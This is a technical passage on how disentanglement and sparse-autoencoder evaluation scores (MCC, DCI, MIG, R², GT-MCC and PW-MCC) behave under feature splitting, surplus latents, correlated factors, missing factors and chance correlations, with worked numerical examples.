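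A large gap between R and MCC suggests that the code contains the factors but mixes them. Lachapelle and colleagues trained encoders on computer-generated images that vary in six factors, such as wall colour and object size. Except under very strong regularisation, all their methods produced codes that were close to a linear map of the factors. But when the factors were uncorrelated, an encoder trained without regularisation had an MCC of only 0.63, while one trained with a sparsity penalty reached 0.99. Varying one factor in the image changed several latents of the first encoder but only one of the second.

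### DCI and the mutual information gap

Eastwood and Williams introduced DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018). It also begins with a probe, a model trained to predict each factor from the code. The probe gives a table of importances, in which Qᵢⱼ ≥ 0 measures how much latent i contributes to predicting factor j. Dividing each row by its sum gives the distribution of latent i's importance over the factors:

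pᵢⱼ = Qᵢⱼ / Σₗ Qᵢₗ.

The entropy H(pᵢ) = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ is zero if the latent matters for only one factor, and log d if it matters equally for all of them. The disentanglement score is

DCI-D = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − H(pᵢ)/log d),

where wᵢ is latent i's share of all the importance in the table.

Completeness uses the columns instead. Dividing each column by its sum gives factor j's distribution over latents, which has entropy Hⱼ. The factor's score is 1 − Hⱼ/log K, and completeness is the average of these scores, weighted by each factor's share of the importance. Informativeness is the average of one minus the probe's normalised prediction error. If the probe is linear and the error is 1 − R²ⱼ, informativeness is the average R²ⱼ.

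A latent that responds to both French and legal text lowers disentanglement. If two latents each carry half of the information about French, completeness falls, but disentanglement can stay at 1 because each latent carries information about only one factor. DCI-D therefore does not penalize splitting a factor across several latents. If K = d and all three scores are 1 with a linear probe, the code matches the factors up to permutation, scaling and constant shifts. With a flexible nonlinear probe, the same scores support only a match up to permutation and elementwise nonlinear transformations.

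Published DCI values are hard to compare because the importances depend on the probe. Klindt and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees and measured how much each latent reduced the training loss. Lachapelle and colleagues used the absolute values of linear regression coefficients. With coefficients, the latents and factors should first be scaled to equal variance, because doubling a latent halves its coefficients and changes its weight in the score. Lachapelle and colleagues also describe disentanglement in the same way as Joshi and colleagues, but their formula takes the entropy over latents for each factor, so the score they report as disentanglement is completeness under the definitions above.

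The mutual information gap (MIG), from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), is another pairwise score. The mutual information I(yⱼ; zᵢ) is the amount by which knowing latent i reduces uncertainty about factor j. For each factor, one takes the most informative latent, a, and the runner-up, b, and computes

MIG = (1/d) Σⱼ [I(yⱼ; z_a) − I(yⱼ; z_b)] / H(yⱼ),

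where H(yⱼ) is the factor's entropy. The gap is large if one latent carries much more information about the factor than any other latent does. MIG resembles completeness, since it has no direct penalty for a latent that is the most informative one for two factors.

Mutual information doesn't change when an invertible function is applied to a latent, so MIG should target the elementwise nonlinear class. In practice, people estimate mutual information by sorting latent values into bins. Klindt and colleagues used an implementation with 20 equal-width bins, and stretching a latent moves values between bins. This may be why Joshi and colleagues found that scores based on mutual information do poorly on elementwise nonlinear codes. They also found that MIG stays below 1 when every latent is a scaled copy of an independent factor, so a MIG below 1 doesn't by itself indicate a flaw in the code.

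### Two mixed factors

Take two independent factors with variance 1, and two latents that each contain some of the other's factor:

z₁ = y₁ + 0.5y₂ and z₂ = 0.5y₁ + y₂.

Each latent has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The correlation of z₁ with y₁ is 1/√1.25 = 0.89, and its correlation with y₂ is 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45. The same holds for z₂ with the factors exchanged, so the best pairing matches z₁ with y₁ and z₂ with y₂, and the MCC is 0.89.

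Solving the two equations for the factors gives

y₁ = (4/3)z₁ − (2/3)z₂ and y₂ = −(2/3)z₁ + (4/3)z₂.

A linear regression can therefore predict both factors perfectly, and R² is 1.

For DCI-D, let the importances be the sizes of these coefficients. The row for z₁ is (4/3, 2/3), which becomes (2/3, 1/3) after dividing by the sum. Its entropy is 0.918 bits out of a possible 1 bit, and the same is true of z₂, so DCI-D is 1 − 0.918, or about 0.08. (Squared coefficients would give 0.28, which shows how much the choice of importance matters.)

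The three scores differ because each measures a different property of the code. The MCC is high because each factor has a latent that shares 80% of its variance. R² is 1 because the code has lost no information about the factors. DCI-D is near zero because predicting either factor exactly takes both latents, with the second weighted half as heavily as the first. The code might be good enough for someone who wants to label the latents, but not for someone who needs a latent to respond to only one factor.

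The scores respond differently from one another when the amount of mixing, ε, changes from 0.5 to other values. The last column assumes Gaussian factors and gives the gap in mutual information before dividing by the entropy. This gap equals log₂(1/ε).

| Mixing ε | MCC | R² | DCI-D | Information gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | unbounded |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.56 | 3.3 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 bit |
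| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.15 bits |

At ε = 0.1, the MCC has barely changed, but DCI-D has fallen by almost half. In this family of codes, the MCC never drops below 0.71, even when the two latents are nearly identical. An MCC of 0.9 here corresponds to latents that contain the wrong factor at half the strength of the right one, so it does not mean that the factors are 90% of the way to being identified.

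Scores can differ this much on trained models too. On one version of the shapes data, Klindt and colleagues report that SlowVAE averaged 0.30 on MIG, 0.65 on DCI disentanglement and 0.70 on (Spearman) MCC. On another version, the rival method scored higher than a third model on DCI (0.42 against 0.32) but slightly lower on MCC (0.42 against 0.46). The MCC difference was smaller than the third model's standard deviation across training runs, so this is weak evidence that the ranking reversed, but the rival method's clear lead on DCI was absent on MCC.

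### Comparing directions instead of activations

SAE papers use the name MCC for two further scores, which compare directions in activation space instead of values on inputs. The GT-MCC (ground-truth MCC) replaces the correlations with cosine similarities between the SAE's atoms and the true factor directions tⱼ:

GT-MCC = (1/d) · max over π of Σⱼ cos(tⱼ, d_π(j)),

where dᵢ is the atom of latent i. The PW-MCC (pairwise MCC) is the same average for the atoms of two separately trained SAEs, with the second dictionary in place of the true directions. If latents can be negative, one takes the absolute value of each cosine. "Pairwise" in this name refers to the pair of SAEs, although both scores are also pairwise in the earlier sense of matching one item with one other.

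Activations and directions can disagree about which feature is wrong. Let the true directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that the activation is (y₁, y₂), and suppose an SAE has

- z₁ = y₁, with an atom along (1, 0.5);
- z₂ = y₂ − 0.5y₁, with the atom (0, 1).

The dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly because the second latent subtracts what the tilted first atom adds. If the factors are independent with variance 1, the first latent correlates perfectly with its factor, but its atom has a cosine of only 0.89 with the true direction. The second atom matches its true direction exactly, but its latent has a correlation of only 0.89 with the factor. The activation MCC and the GT-MCC are both 0.95, the activation MCC because of the second latent's correlation and the GT-MCC because of the first atom's cosine.

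They can also differ in the average. Two SAEs can share the earlier dictionary, with atoms along (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), and still produce different codes. Their PW-MCC is 1 regardless. If those atoms were the true directions, both SAEs would also have a GT-MCC of 1, although at most one of the encoders could return the true code.

The three versions of MCC also require different information. Activation MCC requires the factor values on a set of inputs, and for a language model these can come from labels. GT-MCC requires the true directions, which researchers normally know only for data they generated themselves. PW-MCC requires neither, so researchers can compute it for any pair of SAEs, but it measures only agreement between runs.

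### Where the scores come from and who uses them

Klindt and colleagues took their MCC code from Hyvärinen and Morioka's (2016) work on nonlinear ICA. That code assumed equal numbers of factors, latents and observed signals, so the matching step used every latent exactly once. The three standard equivalence classes also assume equal numbers of factors and latents, because a permutation rearranges a list without changing its length.

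Disentanglement researchers had already departed from this before SAEs. Klindt and colleagues note that models usually have more latents than there are true factors. To use the existing code, they added columns of Gaussian noise to the factors, one for each spare latent, then matched all the latents to columns and averaged only over the real factors. They adopted MCC because some of their factors, such as position and size, were continuous, and the other scores in the standard software library worked only for discrete factors.

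Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning (which looks for factors that are also causal variables), published between 2020 and 2025. They counted 25 papers that used MCC, 9 that used R², 2 that used DCI and none that used MIG. MCC was therefore used in 40% of the papers, although Joshi and colleagues write that most relied on it. At least 26 papers used none of these metrics. Some of those reported how well training had optimised its objective, and others relied on qualitative inspection. MCC was more common in the papers on nonlinear ICA (61%) than in those on causal representation learning (29%).

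The review didn't cover SAE papers, so it shows common practice in the field where MCC originated. It is normal there to have a few more latents than factors, but matching 26 first-letter factors to an SAE with 16,000 latents would leave more than 99% of the latents unmatched and give each factor thousands of candidates.

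## What happens to the scores when there are more features than factors?

Joshi and colleagues claim that the usual scores are unreliable for comparing encoders with more latents than factors (K > d). As K/d grows, the activation MCC can fall even though the code still determines every factor, and DCI-D can rise even though every latent still mixes the factors. They tested this on codes they built from formulas rather than by training an encoder, so the errors come from the scores and not from poor training.

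### What a score should do with surplus latents

Joshi and colleagues first define identification for codes in which K and d differ. Under their Definition 3, an encoder identifies a set of factors if some equal-sized subset of its latents matches those factors up to the allowed transformations. The other latents may be anything. For example, the code (2T, −R, TR) identifies temperature T and resistance R up to permutation and scaling, because its first two latents are rescaled copies of T and R.

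Their Property 3 is the requirement that surplus latents leave the score unchanged. Let f be an encoder with K = d, and let f′ be one with K > d that identifies the same factors up to the same class of transformations. A score M has the property if

|M(f′) − M(f)| ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) goes to zero as the number of samples n grows.

Whether a score should have this property depends on its purpose. A score with the property gives five clean latents the same value whether they are the whole code or appear alongside 45 uninterpretable mixtures. This is reasonable if we only want to know whether the clean latents exist, but less so if someone has to label all 50 latents without knowing which five are clean.

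### Four constructed codes

Joshi and colleagues compared four kinds of code with K > d, using independent factors throughout. In the main experiment, they used five factors and 1000 samples, increased K/d up to 10, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The reported values are approximate.

| Code | Example with two factors | Do single latents recover the factors? | Main change as K/d grew |
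|---|---|---|---|
| Linear copies | 1.3y₁, −0.7y₂, 0.9y₁, −1.5y₂ | Yes, up to scaling | None in MCC, R² or DCI-D |
| Clean latents plus nonlinear mixtures | tanh y₁, y₂³, y₁y₂ | Yes, up to a nonlinear function of each factor | R² collapsed |
| Dense linear mixing | Four different weighted sums of y₁ and y₂ | No, only up to an affine map | DCI-D rose from 0.42 at K/d = 1.5 to 0.80 at 10 |
| Factors spread over separate groups | sin y₁, cos y₁, sin y₂, cos y₂ | No | MCC fell from 0.85 at K/d = 2 to 0.65 at 10 |

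Linear copies were the only code that kept all the main scores stable. The same can't be true of the mutual information gap, because it is zero when a factor's two most informative latents are exact copies.

A moderate surplus of features did little harm to the scores. In a separate run with 20 factors, 1600 samples and twice as many features as factors (K/d = 2), MCC and DCI-D were near 1 for the three codes without dense mixing and clearly lower for the densely mixed one. Joshi and colleagues write that this difference appeared in all metrics, but a linear R² can't detect linear mixing. With five factors the gap was narrower but remained. Comparing encoders of different sizes is riskier, because a densely mixed code with K/d = 10 had a much higher DCI-D than an equally mixed code with K = d.

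The collapse of R² may not violate Property 3. Surplus latents cannot worsen the best possible linear fit, because the regression can give them zero weight, but they can worsen a fit estimated from 800 training inputs and scored on 200 others, especially if some latents take extreme values. Property 3 allows errors that vanish as the amount of data grows, so R² might still satisfy it.

The February 2026 preprint is also inconsistent about these results. In the caption of the opening figure, Joshi and colleagues describe R² as robust to surplus latents and write that DCI-D falls for disentangled codes. But in the experiment section, R² collapses for one of those codes, while DCI-D stays near 1 for the spread factors and rises for the densely mixed code. Their summary table agrees with the section and marks R² as violating Property 3, so the caption is probably wrong. The text also gives 3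 as the largest K/d tested, although the results go up to 10. The paper was published in August 2026 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and its abstract is unchanged apart from spelling. The numbers in the table are from the preprint.

### One concept split over several latents

Adding latents to an existing code cannot lower its MCC when computed on the same samples, because the old pairing is still available. MCC fell for the spread factors because the experiment used a different code at each size. At K/d = 2, each factor had a sine and a cosine. For larger ratios, Joshi and colleagues divided each factor's range into bins and gave each bin its own latent, so exactly one latent per factor was active on any input. With more bins, each latent covers a smaller part of the range.

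The binned code resembles feature splitting in SAEs, and the effect on MCC is easy to calculate for a concept that is either present or absent. Suppose a concept y is present (y = 1) on a fraction p of inputs. The SAE splits it evenly over r latents, exactly one of which has the value 1 whenever the concept is present. Each latent zᵢ is then active on a fraction p/r of inputs, and

- the covariance of y and zᵢ is p/r − p·(p/r) = (p/r)(1 − p);
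- the variance of y is p(1 − p);
- the variance of zᵢ is (p/r)(1 − p/r).

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation

√((1 − p)/(r − p)).

If a concept present on 10% of inputs is split evenly over four latents that never fire together, each latent's correlation with the concept is √(0.9/3.9) = 0.48. The correlation is 0.69 for two latents and 0.30 for ten. For a rare concept split over r latents, it is close to 1/√r. The latents still sum to the concept, so a linear regression on all of them gives an R² of 1. DCI-D can also be 1, because it doesn't penalise splitting.

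Uneven splits lower the MCC much less. If one latent fires on a share s of the concept's occurrences and never otherwise, its correlation with the concept is √(s(1 − p)/(1 − sp)). With p = 0.1 and s = 0.9, that is 0.94. The MCC is therefore low when a concept has no main latent, but it barely drops when the main latent misses a few of the concept's occurrences, so it can be high despite feature absorption.

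A correlation of 0.48 is not a false negative under Definition 3, because the definition requires single latents that match the factors, and a split concept has none. Property 3 therefore doesn't apply to spread factors. In their appendix, Joshi and colleagues use a broader notion of identification in which a readout may combine several latents, and the low MCC is an error only under that notion. The score is right for someone who wants to detect the concept with one latent, but misleading for someone who wants to know whether the code keeps the concept separate from others.

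Under the broader notion, latents that are only on or off can recover a continuous factor only approximately. Suppose a Gaussian factor is divided into ten equally likely bins, with one such latent for each bin. The best single latent, the one for an extreme bin, has a correlation of 0.58 with the factor, a little below the 0.65 in the experiment. All ten together explain 96% of the factor's variance. If each latent also encodes the position within its bin, the code can determine the factor fully.

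### Mixed latents that happen to lie near a factor

MCC can also be too high, because a larger set of mixed latents is more likely to contain one that resembles a given factor. Take two independent factors with variance 1 and latents of the form

z = y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ,

with random angles θ. Each latent's correlation with y₁ is cos θ, apart from the sign, so it depends only on the angle between the latent's direction and the y₁ axis. This angle is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees. K random angles divide the 90 degrees into K + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the latent closest to the axis is on average 90/(K + 1) degrees away.

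The latent closest to a factor's axis is on average 30 degrees away with two latents, 18 with four and about 4 with twenty. Its average correlation with the factor rises from 0.81 to 0.92 and then to 0.99. These are also the expected MCC values, because the latent closest to one axis is the farthest from the other, so the same latent is never the best match for both factors. The score rises even though the typical latent is just as mixed as before, because MCC uses only the best two.

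This effect becomes much weaker as the number of factors grows, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given axis. The table shows the average correlation between a factor and its best latent when every latent is a random mixture of all the factors. With more than two factors, two of them may have the same best latent, but only one can be matched to it, so the MCC can be somewhat lower than these values.

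| Factors d | K = d | K = 10d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

With five factors, as in the main experiment, having ten times as many latents as factors is enough to make a fully mixed code look nearly clean. At the same ratio with 100 factors, the best latent is still a poor match, and we would need more than 10³⁶ random latents to expect one to correlate at 0.9 with a given factor. K/d is therefore a poor measure of the risk that a mixed code will look clean, because the scores in the table range from 0.34 to 0.99 at K/d = 10.

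### Why DCI-D can rise

The rise in DCI-D has a different cause. Suppose a code has two latents, each 20 degrees from an axis:

z₁ = 0.94y₁ + 0.34y₂ and z₂ = 0.34y₁ + 0.94y₂.

Solving for the first factor gives y₁ = 1.23z₁ − 0.45z₂, and the second factor is the mirror image. Both latents matter for both factors, and with the sizes of the coefficients as importances, DCI-D is 0.16. Now add two latents that are mixed just as heavily:

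z₃ = −0.34y₁ + 0.94y₂ and z₄ = 0.94y₁ − 0.34y₂.

The unwanted parts cancel in pairs, so that

y₁ = 0.53(z₁ + z₄) and y₂ = 0.53(z₂ + z₃).

If the probe uses these formulas, each latent matters for only one factor and DCI-D is 1. The MCC is 0.94 with either two or four latents. All four latents are as mixed as the original two, so the increase in DCI-D is a false positive.

With four latents, infinitely many formulas predict the factors perfectly, and the score depends on which one the probe selects. A lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, selects the formulas with cancelling pairs because their coefficients are smaller in total. For y₁, the absolute values add up to 1.06, compared with 1.67 for the original formula. A ridge regression penalises squared coefficients instead, which spreads the weight over all four latents. For y₁, the weights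 are about 0.47 each on z₁ and z₄, 0.17 on z₂ and −0.17 on z₃, and DCI-D is still 0.16. The false positive in this example therefore requires both surplus latents and a probe that selects sparse formulas.

The rise from 0.42 to 0.80 may not have the same explanation. Joshi and colleagues describe the DCI probe as a lasso in one derivation and as nonlinear in their discussion of the spread factors. If the probe was a lasso, a rough count suggests that this effect also weakens with many factors. When the latents are dense random mixtures of d factors, an exact lasso formula typically uses d latents for each factor, or d² choices in total. With five factors and 50 latents, that is 25 choices, so most of the chosen latents can be used for a single factor. With 100 factors and 1000 latents, it is 10,000 choices, so each latent is used for about ten factors on average.

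### How much of this applies to sparse autoencoders?

The densely mixed code is a poor model of an SAE because each of its latents is a weighted sum of all the factors and is nonzero, either positive or negative, on almost every input, whereas an SAE leaves most latents at zero. The largest code in the main experiment had 50 latents, while SAEs often have tens of thousands or more. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only constructed encoders and did not cover discrete factors. Many concepts in language models are discrete, such as whether a word starts with S.

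Mixing in an SAE could still be local. If a few latents combine only "French" and "legal text", only those two factors matter, however many others the network has. The table's first row then applies, with K as the number of latents for this pair. The false positive would require several such latents that mix the two factors in different proportions. None of the constructed codes has this structure, so we can't infer from the experiments how often it occurs in trained SAEs.

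The splitting error carries over more easily, since it only requires one concept to have several latents that fire on different inputs. It also doesn't depend on K/d. A concept split over four latents has the same correlation of about 0.5 whether the SAE has 50 latents or a million.

SAEs on language models may not have more latents than factors. Templeton searched an SAE with 34 million latents for London boroughs and found features for only about 60% of them. Only about 12 million of the latents were alive, meaning they fired at all. A broader check covered chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. An SAE was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data exceeded roughly one divided by the number of live latents. If rare concepts follow the same pattern, a great many have no latent of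 their own.

This SAE had around 22 million unused latents and still lacked features for known concepts, so the number of latents doesn't tell us whether they cover the network's factors. The missing factors also make comparisons with the constructed codes harder, because in all four codes the latents together contained every factor. When an SAE is too narrow and factors are correlated, Chanin and colleagues find that a latent can mix its own factor with one that has no latent. A low score in that case reflects a real failure to recover the factors. Some synthetic studies create this shortage deliberately. In one experiment, Song and colleagues used 400,000 factors and SAEs with 80 to 10,000 latents.

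Splitting can occur even when an SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts, because training may devote several latents to a common concept and none to a rare one. Scoring an SAE with 16,000 latents on the 26 first-letter factors gives more than 600 latents per factor, far above the largest ratio that Joshi and colleagues tested. The extra latents can hide mixing in the MCC score only if some of them come close to a labelled factor, and they don't improve the score of a concept that is evenly split.

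Some evidence suggests that larger SAEs isolate concepts less well. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs on language models, compared dictionaries of about 4000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. Most designs also did worse with size on a test of removing unwanted correlations. The test switches off a fixed number of latents, so a concept spread over more latents would be harder to remove. The decline persisted after controlling for the size of the intervention, and the suspected cause is splitting or absorption. The larger SAEs may also have had too little training, because all sizes were trained for the same number of steps.

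*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts that splitting is partly a temporary effect of SAE size. It assumes that the network has a fixed set of true features, probably far more than any SAE has latents. It proves that under certain conditions, including a suitable choice of sparsity, even an SAE that is too small recovers some of these features, starting with the most common. An extension to hierarchies, in which a specific feature only occurs together with a general one, implies that a sufficiently large SAE recovers both. A general feature that splits as the SAE grows should therefore return when the SAE grows further.

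This was tested on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In all three hierarchies (prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 latents, and some general features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. If this also holds for the internal activations of language models, the MCC for a general concept would fall and then rise again as K grows. The results show that split concepts can return, but two models and three hierarchies are too few to tell how many will.

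## Do correlated concepts, missing factors and small samples distort the scores too?

Problems other than surplus latents can also distort a score. Joshi and colleagues list three more requirements: correlation between the factors should not affect the score, a code that misses an independent factor should not get a perfect score, and pure noise should score near zero. None of the scores they compared fully meets all three.

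### Correlated factors

In *ICE-BeeM* (2020), Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues wrote that a high activation MCC means the true latents were recovered. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still treats a larger MCC as better identification of individual factors. Interpreting MCC this way is risky when factors are correlated, because a latent can then correlate with one factor just by tracking another.

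Take the mixed pair from before, z₁ = y₁ + εy₂ and z₂ = εy₁ + y₂, and let the two factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The covariance of z₁ with y₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of z₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Their correlation is therefore

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

By symmetry, z₂ has the same correlation with y₂. Joshi and colleagues show that this pairing beats the swapped one whenever ε is between 0 and 1, so the expression is also the MCC of the pair. For ε = 0.5, it gives:

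| Correlation ρ between the factors | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC of the mixed pair | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The latents are the same weighted sums in every column. At ρ = 0.9, z₁ correlates at 0.99 with its own factor and at 0.95 with the other.

The effect is larger with more factors. Suppose there are d factors with pairwise correlation ρ, and every latent is the average of all the factors. Each latent then has a correlation of √((1 + (d − 1)ρ)/d) with each factor. With ten factors, the MCC rises from 0.32 at ρ = 0 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9, even though all ten latents are identical. In experiments, Joshi and colleagues also found that the gap between clean and mixed codes narrowed as ρ grew, and mixed codes scored up to 0.97.

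Part of this increase is justified, because a latent that mixes two factors does predict each of them well if they almost always rise and fall together. The high score becomes misleading when someone uses the latent on inputs where the factors don't vary together, for example to find legal text in a collection of French novels.

The checklist in the paper recommends R² for correlated factors, but R² is 1 for the mixed pair at every ρ, so it can't replace the MCC as a test of individual latents. DCI-D is a better test here. The formulas that recover the factors from the latents don't involve ρ, so with their coefficients as importances, DCI-D stays at 0.08. Joshi and colleagues object that DCI-D fell to near zero for even moderately mixed codes and call this a false negative, but it is one only if an affine code is acceptable. The mutual information gap can give even perfectly clean latents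 a low score. With five or more factors, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 for such latents as ρ rose to 0.99, because each latent also became informative about the other factors.

A simple remedy is to remove the correlation from the evaluation data. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), Mueller, Lee and colleagues choose the best latent for each concept on one dataset, then compute its correlation with that concept on another dataset in which the concepts vary independently. The mixed pair would then score 0.89 no matter how correlated the factors were in the first dataset. They don't match latents to concepts one-to-one, so two concepts can share a latent.

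Yao, Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, T-MEX, in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025). For each latent and factor, it tests whether the two are still related when the other factors are held fixed, then counts the results that differ from the pattern expected of a correct code. In the mixed pair, z₁ still depends on y₂ when y₁ is fixed, so the test can detect the mixing at any ρ except 1 or −1. However, each test gives only a yes or no, so with enough data a trace of mixing counts as much as heavy mixing. Testing 16,384 latents against 26 factors at the 5% level would also produce about 21,000 false links, even for a perfect code.

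### Factors that no latent represents

An SAE may have clean latents for some factors and none for the rest. Joshi and colleagues tested this case with ten independent factors and codes that contained rescaled copies of only some of them. The MCC was 1 even when the code kept only one of the ten.

This happened because they averaged only over the matched pairs, and a single latent can form only one pair. That average measures whether the matched latents are correct but not how many factors they cover. Dividing by the number of factors instead, as in the formula given earlier, accounts for the missing factors and gives the same code a score of 0.1. When K is below d, an MCC or GT-MCC is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the sum was divided by. The problem doesn't arise when an SAE with 16,000 latents is scored on 26 first letters, because every letter gets a partner, and a letter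 without a latent of its own has a low correlation with its partner.

Joshi and colleagues make contradictory claims about DCI-D. In Proposition 2, they state that DCI-D approaches 1 as the sample grows, no matter how many independent factors the code drops. But in their plot of the ten-factor experiment, DCI-D falls steadily as factors are dropped, and they describe the same decline in the main text. The proof assumes that every latent has zero importance for a dropped factor, which removes that factor from the weighted average. A lasso probe can satisfy this assumption because it can set every coefficient to zero.

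Probes built from decision trees often assign nonzero importances to dropped factors, because common software rescales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the probe has learned only noise. Suppose the code keeps five of the ten factors, and the importance for each dropped factor is spread evenly over the five latents. Each latent then has an importance of 1 for its own factor and 0.2 for each dropped one, which gives a DCI-D of 0.35. The score would be 0.86 with nine factors kept and 0 with one. This would explain the decline in the plot, although the paper doesn't specify which probe was used.

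A code may also drop a factor that is redundant, and a good score should not penalise it for that. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI-D stayed near 1 after the code dropped the cube. When the dropped factor depended on two others jointly, both scores fell even though the code had lost no information. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy. Their conclusion applies to linear probes but may be too strong in general, since a flexible enough probe can learn the product of two latents.

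Such cases are common among concepts. For example, "French legal text" is present exactly when "French" and "legal text" both are. If those two each occur on 10% of inputs, independently of each other, their latents determine the compound, but a linear regression on them explains only 18% of its variance. An SAE without a latent for the compound would therefore seem incomplete when scored by linear R², even though it has lost no information.

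### What pure noise can score

Even a latent that has nothing to do with a factor will correlate with it slightly on a finite sample. For n inputs, this chance correlation is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that it exceeds t is roughly e^(−nt²/2), so among K unrelated latents, about K·e^(−nt²/2) exceed t. That number falls to one at

t = √(2 ln K / n),

which is approximately the correlation of the best of the K latents. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) supports this approximation. It proves that the largest chance correlation between one variable and many unrelated ones behaves like the maximum of normal variables. Since the MCC uses the best available latent for each factor, noise should score close to this floor, however many factors there are, as long as K is much larger than d.

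Joshi and colleagues derive the same formula but report much higher scores than it predicts. In their experiment, pure noise had an MCC of about 0.83 at K/n = 0.5. The predictions they list beside their results match the formula only if K is 10, so K/n = 0.5 seems to mean 10 latents and 20 samples, for which the formula gives 0.48. They attribute the difference partly to heavy tails in small samples. But *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) gives the exact distribution of chance correlations for normally distributed data, in which very large values are rarer than in the normal approximation. Under that distribution, the best correlation among 10 latents on 20 samples averages only about 0.4.

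A score of 0.83 is too high to be the chance level for 20 samples. One guess is that the software computed the MCC on only the 20% of samples held out for testing probes, which would be four samples. According to Cai and Jiang, a chance correlation on four samples is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so the largest of ten would average 0.91 in absolute value. One-to-one matching would lower the score somewhat.

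The paper's practical rule is that MCC is unreliable whenever K/n exceeds about 0.1. The formula doesn't support this, because it depends on (ln K)/n:

| Latents K | Samples n | K/n | Chance level √(2 ln K / n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 1000 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 16,384 | 163,840 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 16,384 | 1000 | 16 | 0.14 |

The chance level differs by a factor of about twenty among the three rows with the same K/n. In the last row, K/n is far above the supposed limit, yet an MCC of 0.8 would still be far above chance. If K was 10 throughout their comparison, K/n changed only because n did, so the results can't be used to tell a dependence on K/n from a dependence on n alone.

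R² avoids this problem if the regression is scored on held-out inputs, and Joshi and colleagues found that it was near zero for noise throughout. R² would also be inflated if it were scored on the inputs used for fitting. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) shows that the best combination of just four unrelated variables can correlate very highly with a target.

### Latents that rarely fire

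The normal approximation assumes dense latents, which vary on every input, but SAE latents are mostly zero, and for them K/n can matter. The following example is a calculation, not a reported result. Suppose that each of 16,384 latents fires on exactly one of 1000 inputs, chosen at random, and that a concept is also present on exactly one. Each latent has a 1 in 1000 chance of firing on that input, so the expected number of latents that correlate perfectly with the concept is K/n, or about 16.

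The chance level falls quickly as latents and concepts occur more often. The next table shows this for the same 16,384 latents and 1000 inputs, assuming that every latent fires as often as the concept occurs.

| Occurrences in 1000 inputs | Correlation reached by chance | Expected number of latents at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1 |

This range is realistic for SAEs. If 40 of 16,384 latents are active on each input, the average latent fires 2.4 times in 1000 inputs. The number of times a concept occurs in the sample is therefore a better guide than K/n, and a score based on only one or two occurrences means very little.

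Rare firing also makes split concepts hard to recognise. If a concept occurs ten times and ten latents each fire on a different occurrence, each latent has a correlation of 0.31 with the concept. But among 16,384 unrelated latents that each fire once, about 164 would fire on one of those ten inputs by chance and have the same correlation.

Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random encoder with the same K, n and d. For an SAE, the dense noise from such an encoder would set the baseline too low, at 0.14 in this example. Shuffling the concept labels across inputs is better because it preserves how often each latent fires. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physical equations, shuffles each concept 500 times over 4000 grid points and records the best correlation among 512 latents each time. Every real alignment was more than ten standard deviations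 above the shuffled average.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with this many dense latents, a correlation of about 0.11 would already be ten standard deviations above chance. The test can therefore establish that a latent is related to a concept, but not that it represents the concept. Shuffling also treats neighbouring grid points as independent, although physical quantities usually vary smoothly. Words from the same document raise the same problem, and shuffling whole documents would be safer.

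Mueller and colleagues choose latents on one dataset and score them on another. This also removes the advantage of picking the best of many, since an unrelated latent has an expected correlation of zero on new data. A feature that beats chance can still fail a stricter test. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a criterion applied to 405 paired features rejected every null candidate, but an ablation test failed to support 55% of those the criterion accepted.

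### Chance matches between atoms

GT-MCC and PW-MCC compare directions, so their chance level depends on the number of activation dimensions N and not on the number of samples. The cosine between two random directions in N dimensions has the same distribution as a chance correlation on N + 1 samples. In high dimensions, the best of K random atoms therefore has a cosine of about

√(2 ln K / N)

with any given direction. For the 4096 atoms and 768 dimensions of the Pythia-160M example, this is about 0.15.

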